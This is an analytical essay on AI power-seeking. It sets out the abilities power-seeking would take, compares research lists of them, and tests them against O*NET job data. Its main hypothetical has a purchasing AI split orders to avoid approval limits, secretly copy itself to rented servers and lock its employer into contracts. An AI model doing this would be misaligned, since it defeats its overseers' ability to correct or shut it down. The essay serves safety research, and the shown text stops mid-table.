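# The Abilities an AI Needs to Seek Power, and How Many Ordinary Jobs Need Them Too

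## What power-seeking is and which abilities it takes

In AI safety research, power-seeking means that an AI system acts to gain or keep power in ways its designers and users did not intend. Researchers study it because power is useful for almost any purpose, so even a system with a harmless task might have a reason to acquire it. A system that worked to keep its power would also be harder to correct than one that had broken down. To seek power, an AI system needs a handful of abilities, such as planning ahead and predicting how people will react, and people use many of these at work every day.

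Suppose a water pump manufacturer gives an AI system the task of keeping its production line supplied at the lowest cost. The system forecasts which parts the factory will need, collects prices from suppliers, negotiates, and signs orders of up to €20,000. A purchasing director approves larger orders and can switch the system off.

Now suppose the system set out to gain power nobody had given it. More freedom from the director would help it supply parts, because waiting for approval delays orders and it can't supply anything if someone switches it off. The system might split a €60,000 order into four small ones that need no approval. It might rent servers, book them as office software and run a second copy of itself there. Over a year, it might move the company onto contracts so complicated that nobody else could manage them, which would make replacing it very expensive.

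To do all this, the system would have to work out that an approval limit and an off-switch could prevent it from keeping the factory well supplied. It would need to know that it is software running on particular servers, which one particular person can shut down. It would have to follow a plan for months while still doing its usual work of buying gaskets. It would have to guess which orders the director reads closely, what an auditor would query, and what a supplier would agree to without asking questions. It would also have to open an account with a firm that rents out servers, pass the firm's identity check, and pay the bill. When somebody asked about the bill, the system would need a convincing answer, or a way to keep running if it had none.

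Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe a similar system that manages a company's supply chain. It lines up backup suppliers, prefers to have its own computing resources, and resists shutdown at critical periods, because each of these helps keep the supply chain running. They treat all three as ways of keeping options open, which seems right as an account of what helps with a task. But a purchasing director who would thank an employee for finding backup suppliers would be alarmed by one who refused to be replaced. The difference lies in what the people in charge meant the system to have, so a definition of power-seeking has to take their intentions into account.

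### Power, and being able to seek it

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines power as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Examples include money, computing capacity, influence over people and freedom from being stopped. Pump gaskets barely count, because they are useful mainly to people who make pumps. An AI seeks power when it acts to gain or keep this kind of power in ways that its designers and users did not intend. A purchasing system that spends its budget as instructed is not seeking power. A system whose employer, for convenience, lets it sign larger and larger orders is not seeking power either, although it may gain a lot of power this way.

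Power-seeking in this sense can be quite small. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is mostly about AI systems that try to take over the world, but it also lists milder forms: interfering with shutdown or with changes to the system's goals, copying itself off its developer's servers, gathering resources, manipulating people, or helping another AI system do these things. The pump maker's problem is of this milder kind.

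Carlsmith singles out power-seeking among the ways AI can misbehave because, unlike an ordinary accident, a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to correct it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not oppose the people cleaning it. A faulty system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it does not resist being fixed. He grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they are suited to spreading, though they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

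An AI can be able to seek power without being inclined to, just as an accountant can know how to embezzle without wanting to. In discussing how people might lose control of AI, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three factors: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. That opportunity depends on the importance of the systems the AI touches, the channels through which it can act, and the permissions it holds. An AI that is allowed to sign contracts and pay invoices has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot with the same abilities lacks.

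*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on capabilities, partly because research on propensities is sparse, but concedes that the two are sometimes difficult to separate. For example, to test whether a model can deceive, an evaluator has to get it to deceive somebody. A model that does so has also shown some propensity to deceive, at least under the conditions of the test.

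Much of the theoretical argument is about whether AI systems would be inclined to seek power, which does not settle what they could do if they tried. Uuk and colleagues cite a proof by Turner and colleagues (2021) that for most possible reward functions, the best policy for a system that learns from rewards keeps a range of options open, which is a form of seeking power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* contains an objection to this type of argument, borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, yet cars work, because engineers do not pick arrangements at random. Developers likewise select their systems' goals, although the essay leaves open whether they can select them well enough.

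### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that have three properties at once: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it does better than the best humans at a group of tasks that, when done very well, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. Many smaller systems working together can meet the condition if between them they automate the tasks more or less fully. Carlsmith wants to pick out systems whose power-seeking might, in aggregate, disempower nearly all humans, without requiring human-level ability across the board. He admits that the threshold is imprecise and includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone much.

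Agentic planning means that a system "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and bases those plans on models of the world. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. For Carlsmith, a system counts whatever its internal workings, if its behaviour is close enough to planning that an observer can predict it by assuming the system plans. The objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant, and the system need not plan all the time. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A language model that only writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, because writing down a plan is different from choosing its own outputs to bring about a result.

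An agentic planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping various forms of power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests that such a system could describe about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because it models only the Go board. A system that could describe these outcomes but didn't use them in its planning would fail too.

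Carlsmith picked agentic planning and strategic awareness because the usual argument about power applies only to systems with both. According to that argument, power helps with most objectives, so a system can find plans that involve gaining power if it pursues an objective by planning and its model of the world includes what power would bring. It needs the planning to act on what it knows about power, and the knowledge to recognise gaining power as an option. Carlsmith is cautious about all this, and considers confusion about such abstractions one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

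Advanced capability plays a different part in the argument, because it sets the level of ability a system needs before its power-seeking endangers humanity as a whole. The pump maker's system doesn't need to surpass the world's best hackers and negotiators to rent a server secretly. A system can have every ability that power-seeking requires, but at a level that threatens only one purchasing director.

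In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith set out the conditions again in more detail, grouping them under agency, motivation and incentives. The agency conditions are mostly about ability. The system must be able to plan, its planning must drive what it does in the case at hand, it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers must include one that involves going rogue. The other conditions are about what the system wants. Under motivation, it must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to win power and then use it. Someone with ten minutes left to finish a coding task, for example, has little use for a plan to hack into extra computers. Under incentives, going rogue must look better overall than the best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million through her company's payment system, with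 even odds of success and a life on the run if she succeeds. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

### Other lists of the abilities

Carlsmith's properties leave fairly open how a system would gain power in practice. Other lists are more specific. Nick Bostrom gave an early one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), naming six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. In the 2020 debate about what makes a system goal-directed, agency was split into six traits, each a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues extract eight properties from published accounts of how loss of control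 might happen.

| List | Items | What it adds | What it omits or barely covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Advanced capability; agentic planning; strategic awareness | The link between planning and the usefulness of power | Practical means, which appear only as examples of advanced capability |
| Bostrom's superpowers, in *Superintelligence 8* | Intelligence amplification; strategising; social manipulation; hacking; technology research; economic productivity | Ways to get money, hardware and supporters | The system's knowledge of itself and its situation |
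| Six traits of agency (2020) | Self-awareness; planning; judging plans by their outcomes; scale; coherence; flexibility | Detail within planning, such as holding to one plan and adapting it | Other people, resources and opposition |
| Bengio and colleagues | Agentic capabilities; deception; theory of mind; situational awareness; oversight evasion; persuasion; autonomous replication and adaptation | Reading other minds; getting round monitoring | Earning money; a general grasp of what power brings |
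| Uuk and colleagues | Agency; autonomous replication; goal misgeneralisation; persuasion; reward hacking; self-preservation; situational awareness; strategic deception | Resistance to shutdown; two ways in which training goes wrong | Earning money; reading other minds, except as part of persuasion and deception |

Some of the differences come from what each author was trying to explain. Bostrom was writing about world takeover, so he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A purchasing system doesn't need abilities at that level. He also thought that one strong skill could produce others, so that an AI good enough at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. If he is right, it would be harder to make a system safe by leaving out a single ability. The reading-group guide quotes an objection from the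 computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He pointed out that brain size grew more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, but the earlier growth had no such effect.

Two of the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues describe, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, are hardly abilities. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the way training scores success. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both properties help explain why a system might be inclined to pursue something its developers did not want. Self-preservation is a mixed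 case. Uuk and colleagues define it as an attempt to resist shutdown and call it a special case of power-seeking, so it is something a system would use its abilities to do. Grey and Segerie go further and include power-seeking itself, which they define as a tendency, in a list of dangerous capabilities, so their list cannot help identify which abilities power-seeking takes.

None of these lists establishes which abilities would be enough for an AI to seek power. Bengio and colleagues call theirs non-exhaustive and report that experts disagree about which combination or level of capabilities would be required. Uuk and colleagues note that their sources treat the properties as necessary contributors, and that nobody has shown the whole set to be sufficient.

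### Five component abilities

If we leave out the items that describe goals gone wrong and treat superhuman strength as a matter of degree, the remaining items in these lists sort fairly well into five groups.

- Agentic planning is making and executing plans, in Carlsmith's sense. Bostrom's strategising belongs to it, as do the agency in the two lists from 2026 and the traits of coherence and flexibility.
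- Understanding how power works is chiefly strategic awareness. It includes situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, for instance that it is an AI model and that someone is testing it.
- Modelling other agents is inferring what people or other AI systems believe and want, and predicting how they will respond. Psychologists call the inferring part theory of mind. Persuasion, manipulation and deception all draw on it.
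- Resource acquisition is obtaining new money, computing capacity, access or labour, as opposed to allocating what one already has. Economic productivity and much of hacking belong to it.
- Evading interference is keeping others from stopping, correcting or limiting what one does. The most important of these others is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. Oversight evasion, resistance to shutdown and some deception fall under this heading.

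Other divisions would also work. One could treat deception as a separate ability, as both lists from 2026 do, or separate a system's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of power. The five abilities also overlap. When the purchasing system copies itself to a rented server, it uses its knowledge of what it is and where it runs, acquires computing capacity, and makes the director's off-switch less effective.

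These abilities also differ in how general they are. Planning and strategic awareness are general. A system that can schedule deliveries around a port strike could also plan how to hide a server bill, and a buyer who understands why a sole supplier can dictate prices understands something about power that applies well outside purchasing. Modelling other agents is nearly as general. Acquiring resources and evading interference are closer to uses of these general abilities, so one might suspect that a system with planning, strategic awareness and a good model of other people would need little else to do both.

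The evidence on copying suggests that the abilities to obtain resources and evade oversight do not follow entirely from general abilities. Grey and Segerie report that, in tests published by 2025, AI models could already set up rented cloud servers and write code that spreads itself, but failed to pass identity checks or get past realistic security measures. A system can be a good general planner and still lack such specific skills for a while, although the same review warns that models could overcome the remaining barriers within a few generations. Another reason to separate the two from general abilities is that a job may demand a great deal of planning without ever giving the worker occasion to obtain new resources or evade oversight. An employer who hires for that job, or builds an AI system for it, has no need to look for either ability.

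In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a lot of useful cognitive labour from AI systems without the dangerous combination of properties, such as systems that have little strategic awareness or consider only short periods of time. He also thinks AI companies are by default heading towards systems with most of that combination, because a good assistant or employee would have it. Which prospect matters more depends on what ordinary jobs require. If ordinary work needs all five abilities, an AI that can do it would also be able to seek power, whether or not it was inclined to, but developers might be able to leave out an ability that ordinary work rarely needs.

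## How to tell whether a job needs an ability

People who say a job needs planning may mean any of four things, only one of which implies that no AI system could do the job without planning.

Purchasing at the pump maker can illustrate all four. The strongest claim is that the work requires planning, meaning that nobody could do it acceptably without planning. Buying gaskets doesn't, because a rule that orders 500 more whenever the stock falls below 200 will keep the shelf full. But buying a casting that takes five months to arrive probably does, because somebody has to work out in April what the factory will build in September.

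A weaker claim is that planning is an advantage, meaning that buyers who plan do the work better or more cheaply. The gasket rule works, but a buyer who looks ahead might notice that the supplier cuts its prices every January. Competition can turn an advantage into a requirement, because whether work is acceptable depends partly on what rival firms achieve.

When people say that a buyer's job needs planning, they sometimes mean only that human buyers plan. But human buyers also make phone calls and take suppliers to lunch, and software may not need to do either. The fact that humans do something in a job is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would have to do it.

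Finally, an ability may be a byproduct of the cheapest way to build a system for the job, whether or not the job uses it. Suppose the company wants software to read suppliers' emails, and the cheapest option is a language model trained on a large share of the text on the internet. The model will probably also contain information about how companies shut down old software, which it doesn't need for reading those emails.

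Whether a developer can leave out an ability depends on which claim is true. If the ability is a human habit, the system loses nothing without it. If it is an advantage, the system performs somewhat worse without it. If it is a byproduct, the developer has to find another way of building the system, which may be more expensive or may not exist yet. If it is a requirement, the system can't do the job without it.

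### Carlsmith's three reasons

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect companies to build AI systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness. He calls them usefulness, available techniques and byproducts of sophistication.

He argues that many tasks "require or substantially benefit from" planning and strategic awareness, so an ability can be useful for a job even if the job doesn't require it. Planning is a general way to get results in complicated, unfamiliar settings with few chances for trial and error. Examples include launching a product, running a scientific experiment, and smaller parts of such work, such as gathering information or dividing up a budget. Strategic awareness is close to a basic understanding of what is going on, which helps a system deal with people and notice ways to reach its goal. He thinks planning could help even a system that only answers questions, because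 a good forecast may depend on deciding which data to collect and which line of reasoning to follow.

The other two reasons concern byproducts in the broad sense used above. The first, available techniques, is that a company may find it cheaper to train one general system that learns new tasks quickly than to automate each task separately, especially because many useful tasks come with little training data. The general system might plan and understand its situation even if a particular task needs neither ability. The second, byproducts of sophistication, is that the abilities can appear even though nobody aimed for them. For example, a system trained only to predict text might come to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and its developers might not be able to tell.

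To show why he counts all this as an incentive, Carlsmith imagines that tables are cheapest to make from flammable wood. Demand for tables then gives carpenters an incentive to make flammable ones, even though customers would happily buy tables that don't burn.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning that systems with these properties are not uniquely useful. How much comfort this should give seems to depend on whether less useful properties would also emerge less often. He expects planning to emerge unasked mainly where it helps with the task, so if planning turned out to be less useful, it should also emerge less often. But a model trained on internet text learns about companies, governments and off-switches whatever its eventual job, and Carlsmith doubts that such training is a good way to limit what a system understands about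 its position. Finding that most jobs don't require strategic awareness would therefore be less reassuring than finding that they don't require planning.

He also lists reasons why an automated economy might do without such systems. AI systems may benefit from specialising, as factory workers do, and specialised systems may have less need of either ability. Companies may avoid the abilities because they are risky, or because a system that has them might deserve moral concern. He was writing in 2021, and most AI systems at the time lacked one or both abilities, which he saw as a possible clue to what would be economically valuable.

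### When AI does the work differently

Carlsmith warns against inferring what an AI will need for a task from how humans do it. People do most jobs by planning and by understanding what is going on around them, but it doesn't follow that an AI would have to do the same. His impression is that the track record of such inferences is "quite poor". He doesn't count cases, but we can test his warning on chess, StarCraft, translation and driving.

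In chess, the inference holds up fairly well for planning. Good human players think ahead, and Carlsmith classes the programs AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners. MuZero learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan moves. But neither program needs to understand anything beyond the board, so playing chess at champion level doesn't require a broad understanding of the world.

StarCraft is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other in real time. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far the program AlphaStar represents the long-term consequences of its actions, even though it carries out complex, flexible strategies over long games, which one would expect to take high-level planning. This case shows that strong play is poor evidence of human-style planning, though it doesn't refute the inference from complex strategy to planning.

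Translation is the clearest evidence against the inference. A human translator thinks about what the author meant and how the reader will take it. Yet Carlsmith lists translation among the tasks that didn't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level machines had reached by 2021.

Driving seems to need planning but not a broad understanding of what is going on. As Carlsmith understood the self-driving cars of 2021, they combined a route planner, which used a fairly simple model of the world, with short-term predictions of what others on the road would do. He counts them as planners, but doubts that they could answer a question about what would happen if someone tried to switch them off.

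So the warning is stronger for strategic awareness than for planning. It also comes from tasks that suit machines unusually well. Game programs can play millions of practice games, and translation software can learn from vast numbers of translated sentences, but a purchasing director can't practice for a port strike that way. The argument from usefulness is strongest where practice and data are scarce, and the failures in games and translation are weaker evidence there about what an AI would need.

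Language-model agents, which companies have used widely since 2025, are harder to score. An agent is a language model that can run programs, search for information or send messages, continuing from each result until it finishes a task. When asked to fix a bug, it will typically write out some steps, edit the code, run the tests and change its approach if they fail. This is close enough to planning to meet Carlsmith's standard, which depends on how a system behaves. In 2021 he gave writing complex code as an example of work that might not require planning. For long programming tasks, the simple guess that programming requires planning looks more plausible now than it did then.

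This doesn't show that the job needs the ability, though. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers train agents to work through problems in steps, so an agent may plan out of habit even when the job doesn't require it. Even a thousand systems that have an ability can't show that a task requires it, because a single system that does the task acceptably without the ability would prove otherwise.

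The same models strengthen the byproduct argument. A company can now translate its contracts with a general language model that can usually also explain what would happen if someone gave it more computing power or turned it off. Carlsmith was right that translation doesn't require this understanding, but a model used for translation now usually has it anyway. That doesn't show whether the model uses this knowledge when it makes plans.

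### Tasks, occupations and the whole economy

A claim that work needs an ability can be about a single task, an occupation or the whole economy. Recording incoming goods takes almost no planning, but a purchasing manager who does this also has many other tasks, some of which do take planning, and has to decide what to do first. An occupation can therefore require planning even if most of its individual tasks do not. For the same reason, an AI system that does half of a person's tasks may not need every ability the person needs.

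How much of the economy needs an ability depends on whether one counts workers or wages. Suppose the pump maker employs 90 assemblers at €30,000 a year and 10 managers at €120,000, and only the managers' work requires strategic awareness. Then 10% of the workers need it, but they earn about 31% of the wages. The share of workers better measures how common the ability is in ordinary jobs. The share of wages comes closer to what employers might pay for an AI with that ability, although wages also depend on how many people can do the job and how many want it.

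### What O*NET measures

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the most detailed public source on what jobs involve. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release of this US government database contains data from workers and occupational experts for 912 occupations. The O*NET websites also include employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a researcher can weight O*NET's ratings by the number of people in each job.

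Workers in an occupation answer O*NET questionnaires about their activities and knowledge. Where such workers are few or hard to reach, O*NET turns to experts, who must have worked in the occupation for at least a year and have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor. Trained analysts rate skills and abilities after reviewing what the workers reported. Eight analysts rate each of 35 skills for every occupation they cover. Since December 2025, the data on work styles has come from a method that combines AI with expert judgement.

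Most items have two scores. The questionnaire in O*NET's *Generalized Work Activities* asks workers how important an activity is "to the performance of your current job", and then what level of it the job needs. Importance runs from 1 to 5 and level from 0 to 7. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* gives the formula that converts both to a scale from 0 to 100:

S = (O − L) / (H − L) × 100

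Here O is the original rating, and L and H are the lowest and highest possible ratings. An importance rating of 3 becomes 50, and a level rating of 5 becomes 71.

A skill can be important to two jobs but needed at different levels. Speaking is important to both lawyers and paralegals, but its level is 70 for lawyers and 54 for paralegals. Interviewing job applicants is at 57 on the scale, and arguing a case before the US Supreme Court is at 85. Each skill's scale has its own examples, so a level of 70 in speaking is not equivalent to a level of 70 in negotiation.

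O*NET's entry for *Purchasing Managers* describes the job closest to that of the pump maker's purchasing director. As of May 2026, it gave negotiation an importance of 72, which is about 3.9 on the original five-point scale. In an example from O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), all eight analysts rated negotiation 2 out of 5 for farm equipment mechanics, which converts to a low score of 25. The 47-point gap between these jobs is meaningful, but a three-point gap would not be, because a single analyst answering 4 instead of 3 moves the converted score by about three points.

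### Matching the five abilities to O*NET

The O*NET database has no items on power-seeking, so one can only compare definitions and look for the nearest match. There is a precedent for regrouping the items. The Oregon Employment Department's *A Look at New Skills Data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics* explains that the Bureau builds its own skill categories from them.

| Component ability | Nearest O*NET items (importance for purchasing managers) | Closeness of the match |
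|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | Organizing, Planning, and Prioritizing Work (83); Developing Objectives and Strategies (74) | Good, though neither item gives the length of the plans |
| Understanding how power works | Administration and Management (82); Law and Government (71); Systems Analysis (63) | Loose; knowledge of institutions and systems, with nothing on one's own place in them |
| Modelling other agents | Social Perceptiveness (72); Negotiation (72); Persuasion (66) | Good |
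| Resource acquisition | Monitoring and Controlling Resources (63); Staffing Organizational Units (58); Management of Financial Resources (56); Management of Material Resources (56) | Partial; mostly about using resources one already has |
| Evading interference | None | None |

Modelling other agents has the closest match in O*NET. O*NET defines social perceptiveness as noticing how others react and understanding why, which is close to how psychologists describe theory of mind. Negotiation fits slightly less well than its name suggests, because O*NET defines it as bringing people together and reconciling their differences. That sounds more like settling a quarrel than bargaining for a lower price on castings.

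The names are more misleading for resource acquisition. Management of Financial Resources means deciding how to spend money and accounting for it. A manager could be excellent at this without ever bringing in new money. Recruiting staff and obtaining equipment are closer to acquiring resources, but a purchasing manager normally does both with the employer's money and permission. A high score on these items shows that a job involves resources, but not whether the worker has to find new ones.

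None of the 41 work activities and 35 skills that O*NET lists for purchasing managers involves keeping an employer from stopping or correcting one's work. Some of the job's tasks require working within the employer's controls, such as preparing contract awards that need the board's approval (81) and checking orders and contracts against company policy (80). O*NET's closest measure of freedom from interference is a question about how much freedom the job offers to make decisions without supervision. Of respondents, 32% reported a lot of freedom, 58% some and 11% limited freedom. But the employer grants this freedom, so a manager who uses it isn't evading the employer's control.

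We can't conclude much from the missing item, because O*NET describes jobs as workers, experts and analysts see them, and few workers would report that they hide things from their boss. The absence is consistent with employers not asking for evasion, but it can't show how much of the ability to evade comes with the skills they do ask for. O*NET plans to add electronic performance monitoring to the working conditions it records. That might eventually show which workers are monitored, but not which of them could evade the monitoring.

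Even where the match is good, the ratings leave a lot of room for judgement. Purchasing managers score 66 on the skill of persuasion but only 38 on the activity O*NET calls "Selling or Influencing Others", though both definitions mention changing people's minds. The scores may differ because analysts rate skills while workers or experts rate activities, or because the activity's definition also mentions selling goods, which buyers don't normally do. Depending on which score is used, purchasing can appear to need a lot of persuasion or very little. The groups of respondents can also be small, and example rows in the dictionary are based on answers from 18, 20 and 28 people.

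The larger difficulty is that the ratings describe people. Analysts rated speech clarity at 72 for purchasing managers, the same as negotiation. A human manager who mumbles on the phone will have trouble with suppliers, but an AI system that does all its purchasing in writing doesn't need to speak. It probably still needs some ability to negotiate. A reader can't learn this difference from the scores, and has to look at the task itself and ask whether a system could do it acceptably without the ability.

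## Planning towards distant outcomes

Suppose a port strike is about to hold up the pump maker's castings, and the purchasing director asks an AI system for a plan. The system writes a sensible one that splits the order between road and rail. Agentic planning would also require the system to choose its own actions based on the results it expects from them, keep at the plan until the castings arrive, and change the plan if the rail company cancels.

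Like the business plan in Carlsmith's example, the two pages have no effect on the castings until somebody books a train. A thermostat does act, and it corrects for disturbances, such as by turning the heating back on after someone opens a window. But it has no model of the world to predict the results of its actions. Its corrections are closer to pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which Carlsmith describes as more like a reflex than a plan. AlphaGo does plan, and it works out a new move after each reply from its opponent, but its plans extend no further than the end of the game.

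A planner can choose a good plan and then not carry it out. Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives the example of a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. Other planners persist but can't adapt, like a buyer who keeps waiting for a cancelled train. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence, adaptability and dexterity as separate skills that long tasks depend on. The researchers wrote small tests for these skills and compared the scores with results on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench results at r = 0.95. The result is preliminary, and adaptability may not cause the better coding, because a model that is better at nearly everything will do better on both tests.

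Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already plan, act on their plans and stick to them, at least in weak forms. He is less sure whether they care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful.

### Long tasks and distant outcomes

People call a task long if it takes many hours of work or if its results arrive much later. A clerk who types 10,000 old invoices into a database may be busy for months without thinking beyond the next invoice. A purchasing director can sign a ten-year warehouse lease after an afternoon's work, and whether the lease was wise may depend on what happens in year eight.

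How far ahead a worker cares about outcomes is separate from how far ahead they can plan. A buyer who is leaving in June may competently order castings for September without caring much whether they arrive. Power-seeking depends on how far ahead an agent cares, and the distance required varies with the kind of power and how fast the agent works. Carlsmith generally imagines dangerous AI agents as caring about results more than a month away.

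An AI could therefore do 40 hours' worth of programming and care only that the program passes its tests. The growing length of the tasks that AI can do would be stronger evidence about power-seeking if long, difficult work required steering towards a distant outcome. In 2023 and 2024, some people came close to claiming that it does.

### Barnett and Gillen's argument

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that an AI able to do certain kinds of hard work will behave as if it is pursuing outcomes. The paper calls this behaviour "approximately consequentialist", a term that here has nothing to do with ethics.

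1. People will want AI to carry out very large projects, such as curing cancer. These take a great many actions, and only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions would succeed.
2. People can describe success in such a project, but they can't list the steps. A baker can follow a recipe, whereas someone who wants a cure for cancer can only say what the cure should do, such as remove the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed.
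3. The obstacles are varied and often new. The designer of a fusion rocket may have to test a producer's steel, find that it is poor, and then renegotiate or change suppliers.
4. No system can store an answer to every obstacle in advance. Working out all the answers would take a huge amount of computation, and stored answers fail when an entirely new kind of obstacle turns up. It is more efficient to wait for an obstacle and then work out what to do.
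5. To work out what to do, the system needs some way of recognising which actions lead to success. It therefore has to keep track of the outcome it is supposed to reach.

Some researchers conclude that one can predict the behaviour of a system that plans towards distant outcomes by assuming that it picks actions to reach a particular outcome. If it has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal, it will probably overcome another similar one.

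Barnett and Gillen also define an outcome-directed goal formally. Let *a* be the system's early actions, *s* the later state of the relevant part of the world, and *g* whether the system achieved the goal. The goal is outcome-directed if

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another, and ε is a small number. The formula means that once you know the later state, knowing the earlier actions gives you almost no more information about whether the system succeeded. If the goal is to have 400 castings in the warehouse on 1 September, you can check by counting them, without knowing who phoned whom in April. But to check whether the system followed a rule such as "never lie to a supplier", you need to know what was said on those calls.

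They expect real systems to combine outcomes with rules, like a chess player who tries to reach checkmate using only legal moves. But they think the outcome will drive most of the problem-solving, partly because simple rules are easy to get around. For example, a system forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which true things to mention. They don't claim that a system would pursue its outcome perfectly or by any means necessary.

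This argument is fairly convincing for projects on the scale of curing cancer, since it is hard to see how a system could get through years of unfamiliar problems without keeping track of its goal. But few people have jobs like that, and Barnett and Gillen concede in a footnote that some tasks are economically useful without having all these characteristics. Their example is writing relatively simple code, and they accept that an AI can easily be both capable of such work and safe. They claim only that this AI couldn't dramatically speed up research, meaning roughly a thirtyfold increase, with AI doing 97% of the work.

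Most ordinary jobs fall between simple code and a cure for cancer. The pump maker's buyer also has to reach an outcome despite obstacles, such as a supplier who goes bankrupt or sends the wrong alloy. But thousands of buyers have faced these obstacles before, and many wrote about them, so a system trained on that writing could deal with a lot of them by doing what people usually do. Similarly, Barnett and Gillen wrote that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, could be described as pursuing outcomes on problems close to its training data, but that this description was wrong relatively often when the obstacles were new.

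The argument also doesn't specify how far away the outcome is. It includes the example of a coding assistant that has to track down an unusual hardware fault, which may be an entirely new problem but take only a few hours to solve. The assistant has to plan, but not beyond those few hours.

### Does long work require wanting something?

Nate Soares, who like Barnett and Gillen worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) in reply to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much. They asked when those who had predicted AI agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long-horizon tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that he considered the two observations "more-or-less the same fact".

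Soares argues that the world is too large and surprising for a long plan to survive unchanged. To reach a distant target, a system has to notice what has gone wrong, find a way around it, and head for the same target again. A system that changed targets at every obstacle would rarely reach any of them. Soares calls this persistence wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings. He would therefore find it contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, if an AI succeeded at long-horizon tasks without wanting anything in this sense. He adds that the system's target need not be the one its developers chose, and that someone trying to shut it down would be another obstacle to reaching that target.

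Soares says the point seems almost tautological to him. In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the argument goes wrong here. If wanting X means only that a system proposes good strategies that adapt to obstacles when asked to get X, then anyone can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on a kind of wanting that people can't control or test so easily, and Christiano accused Soares of switching between the two meanings.

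Defenders of Soares answered that nobody can write a complete plan for a long project in advance, because the plan would need a branch for every possible surprise. Even a chess program can't list its winning moves before the game starts, and has to keep running throughout the game. Another commenter suggested that people could ask the system for the best next action each time something happened. The system could then give good advice throughout a long project even if its only goal was to give a good answer.

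One reply described how a company might train such a system. A person would rate each hour of its work by how well it seemed to serve an objective six months away. The system might learn to care about pleasing the rater, while the rater thought about the six-month objective. The commenter accepted that this system might do worse than one trained on the actual six-month results, but said that training on those results would be very expensive. Others objected that if a program keeps asking a model for the next step towards a target and then carries it out, the program and the model together may pursue the target even if the model alone doesn't.

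Christiano's objection seems right about motivation, since a system can work on a long project without caring about distant outcomes. But it does less to weaken the claim about ability. A system that keeps a six-month project on course can plan for six months, no matter who chose the project or how often someone has to prompt it. It could use the same skill for another objective.

In 2025, Carlsmith questioned how much commercial pressure there is for AI that cares about the distant future. Many of the tasks people want done are short enough that large-scale power-seeking would be of little use, even to a very competent agent. He sees no strong argument that AI systems would be commercially useful if they cared about an unlimited future, and he doubts that people typically want to build an AI that makes as much money as possible "over all time". But he thinks some tasks do require planning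 further ahead, such as helping a company grow over the next five years or managing somebody's retirement savings. Five years would give the pump maker's system enough time to copy itself to a rented server and tie the company into complicated contracts. Training could also accidentally make a system care about the distant future, for example if a model that developers meant to be harmless came to care about preventing harm far into the future.

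### How far ahead jobs look

The psychologist Elliott Jaques tried to measure something close to how far ahead workers plan, which O*NET's ratings don't record. He began this work after the Second World War at the Glacier Metal Company, an engineering firm in London. His "time span of discretion" is the target completion time of the longest task in a job that the worker must carry out using their own judgement. In *Requisite Organization* (1989), he sorted jobs into seven levels.

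| Time span | Typical role |
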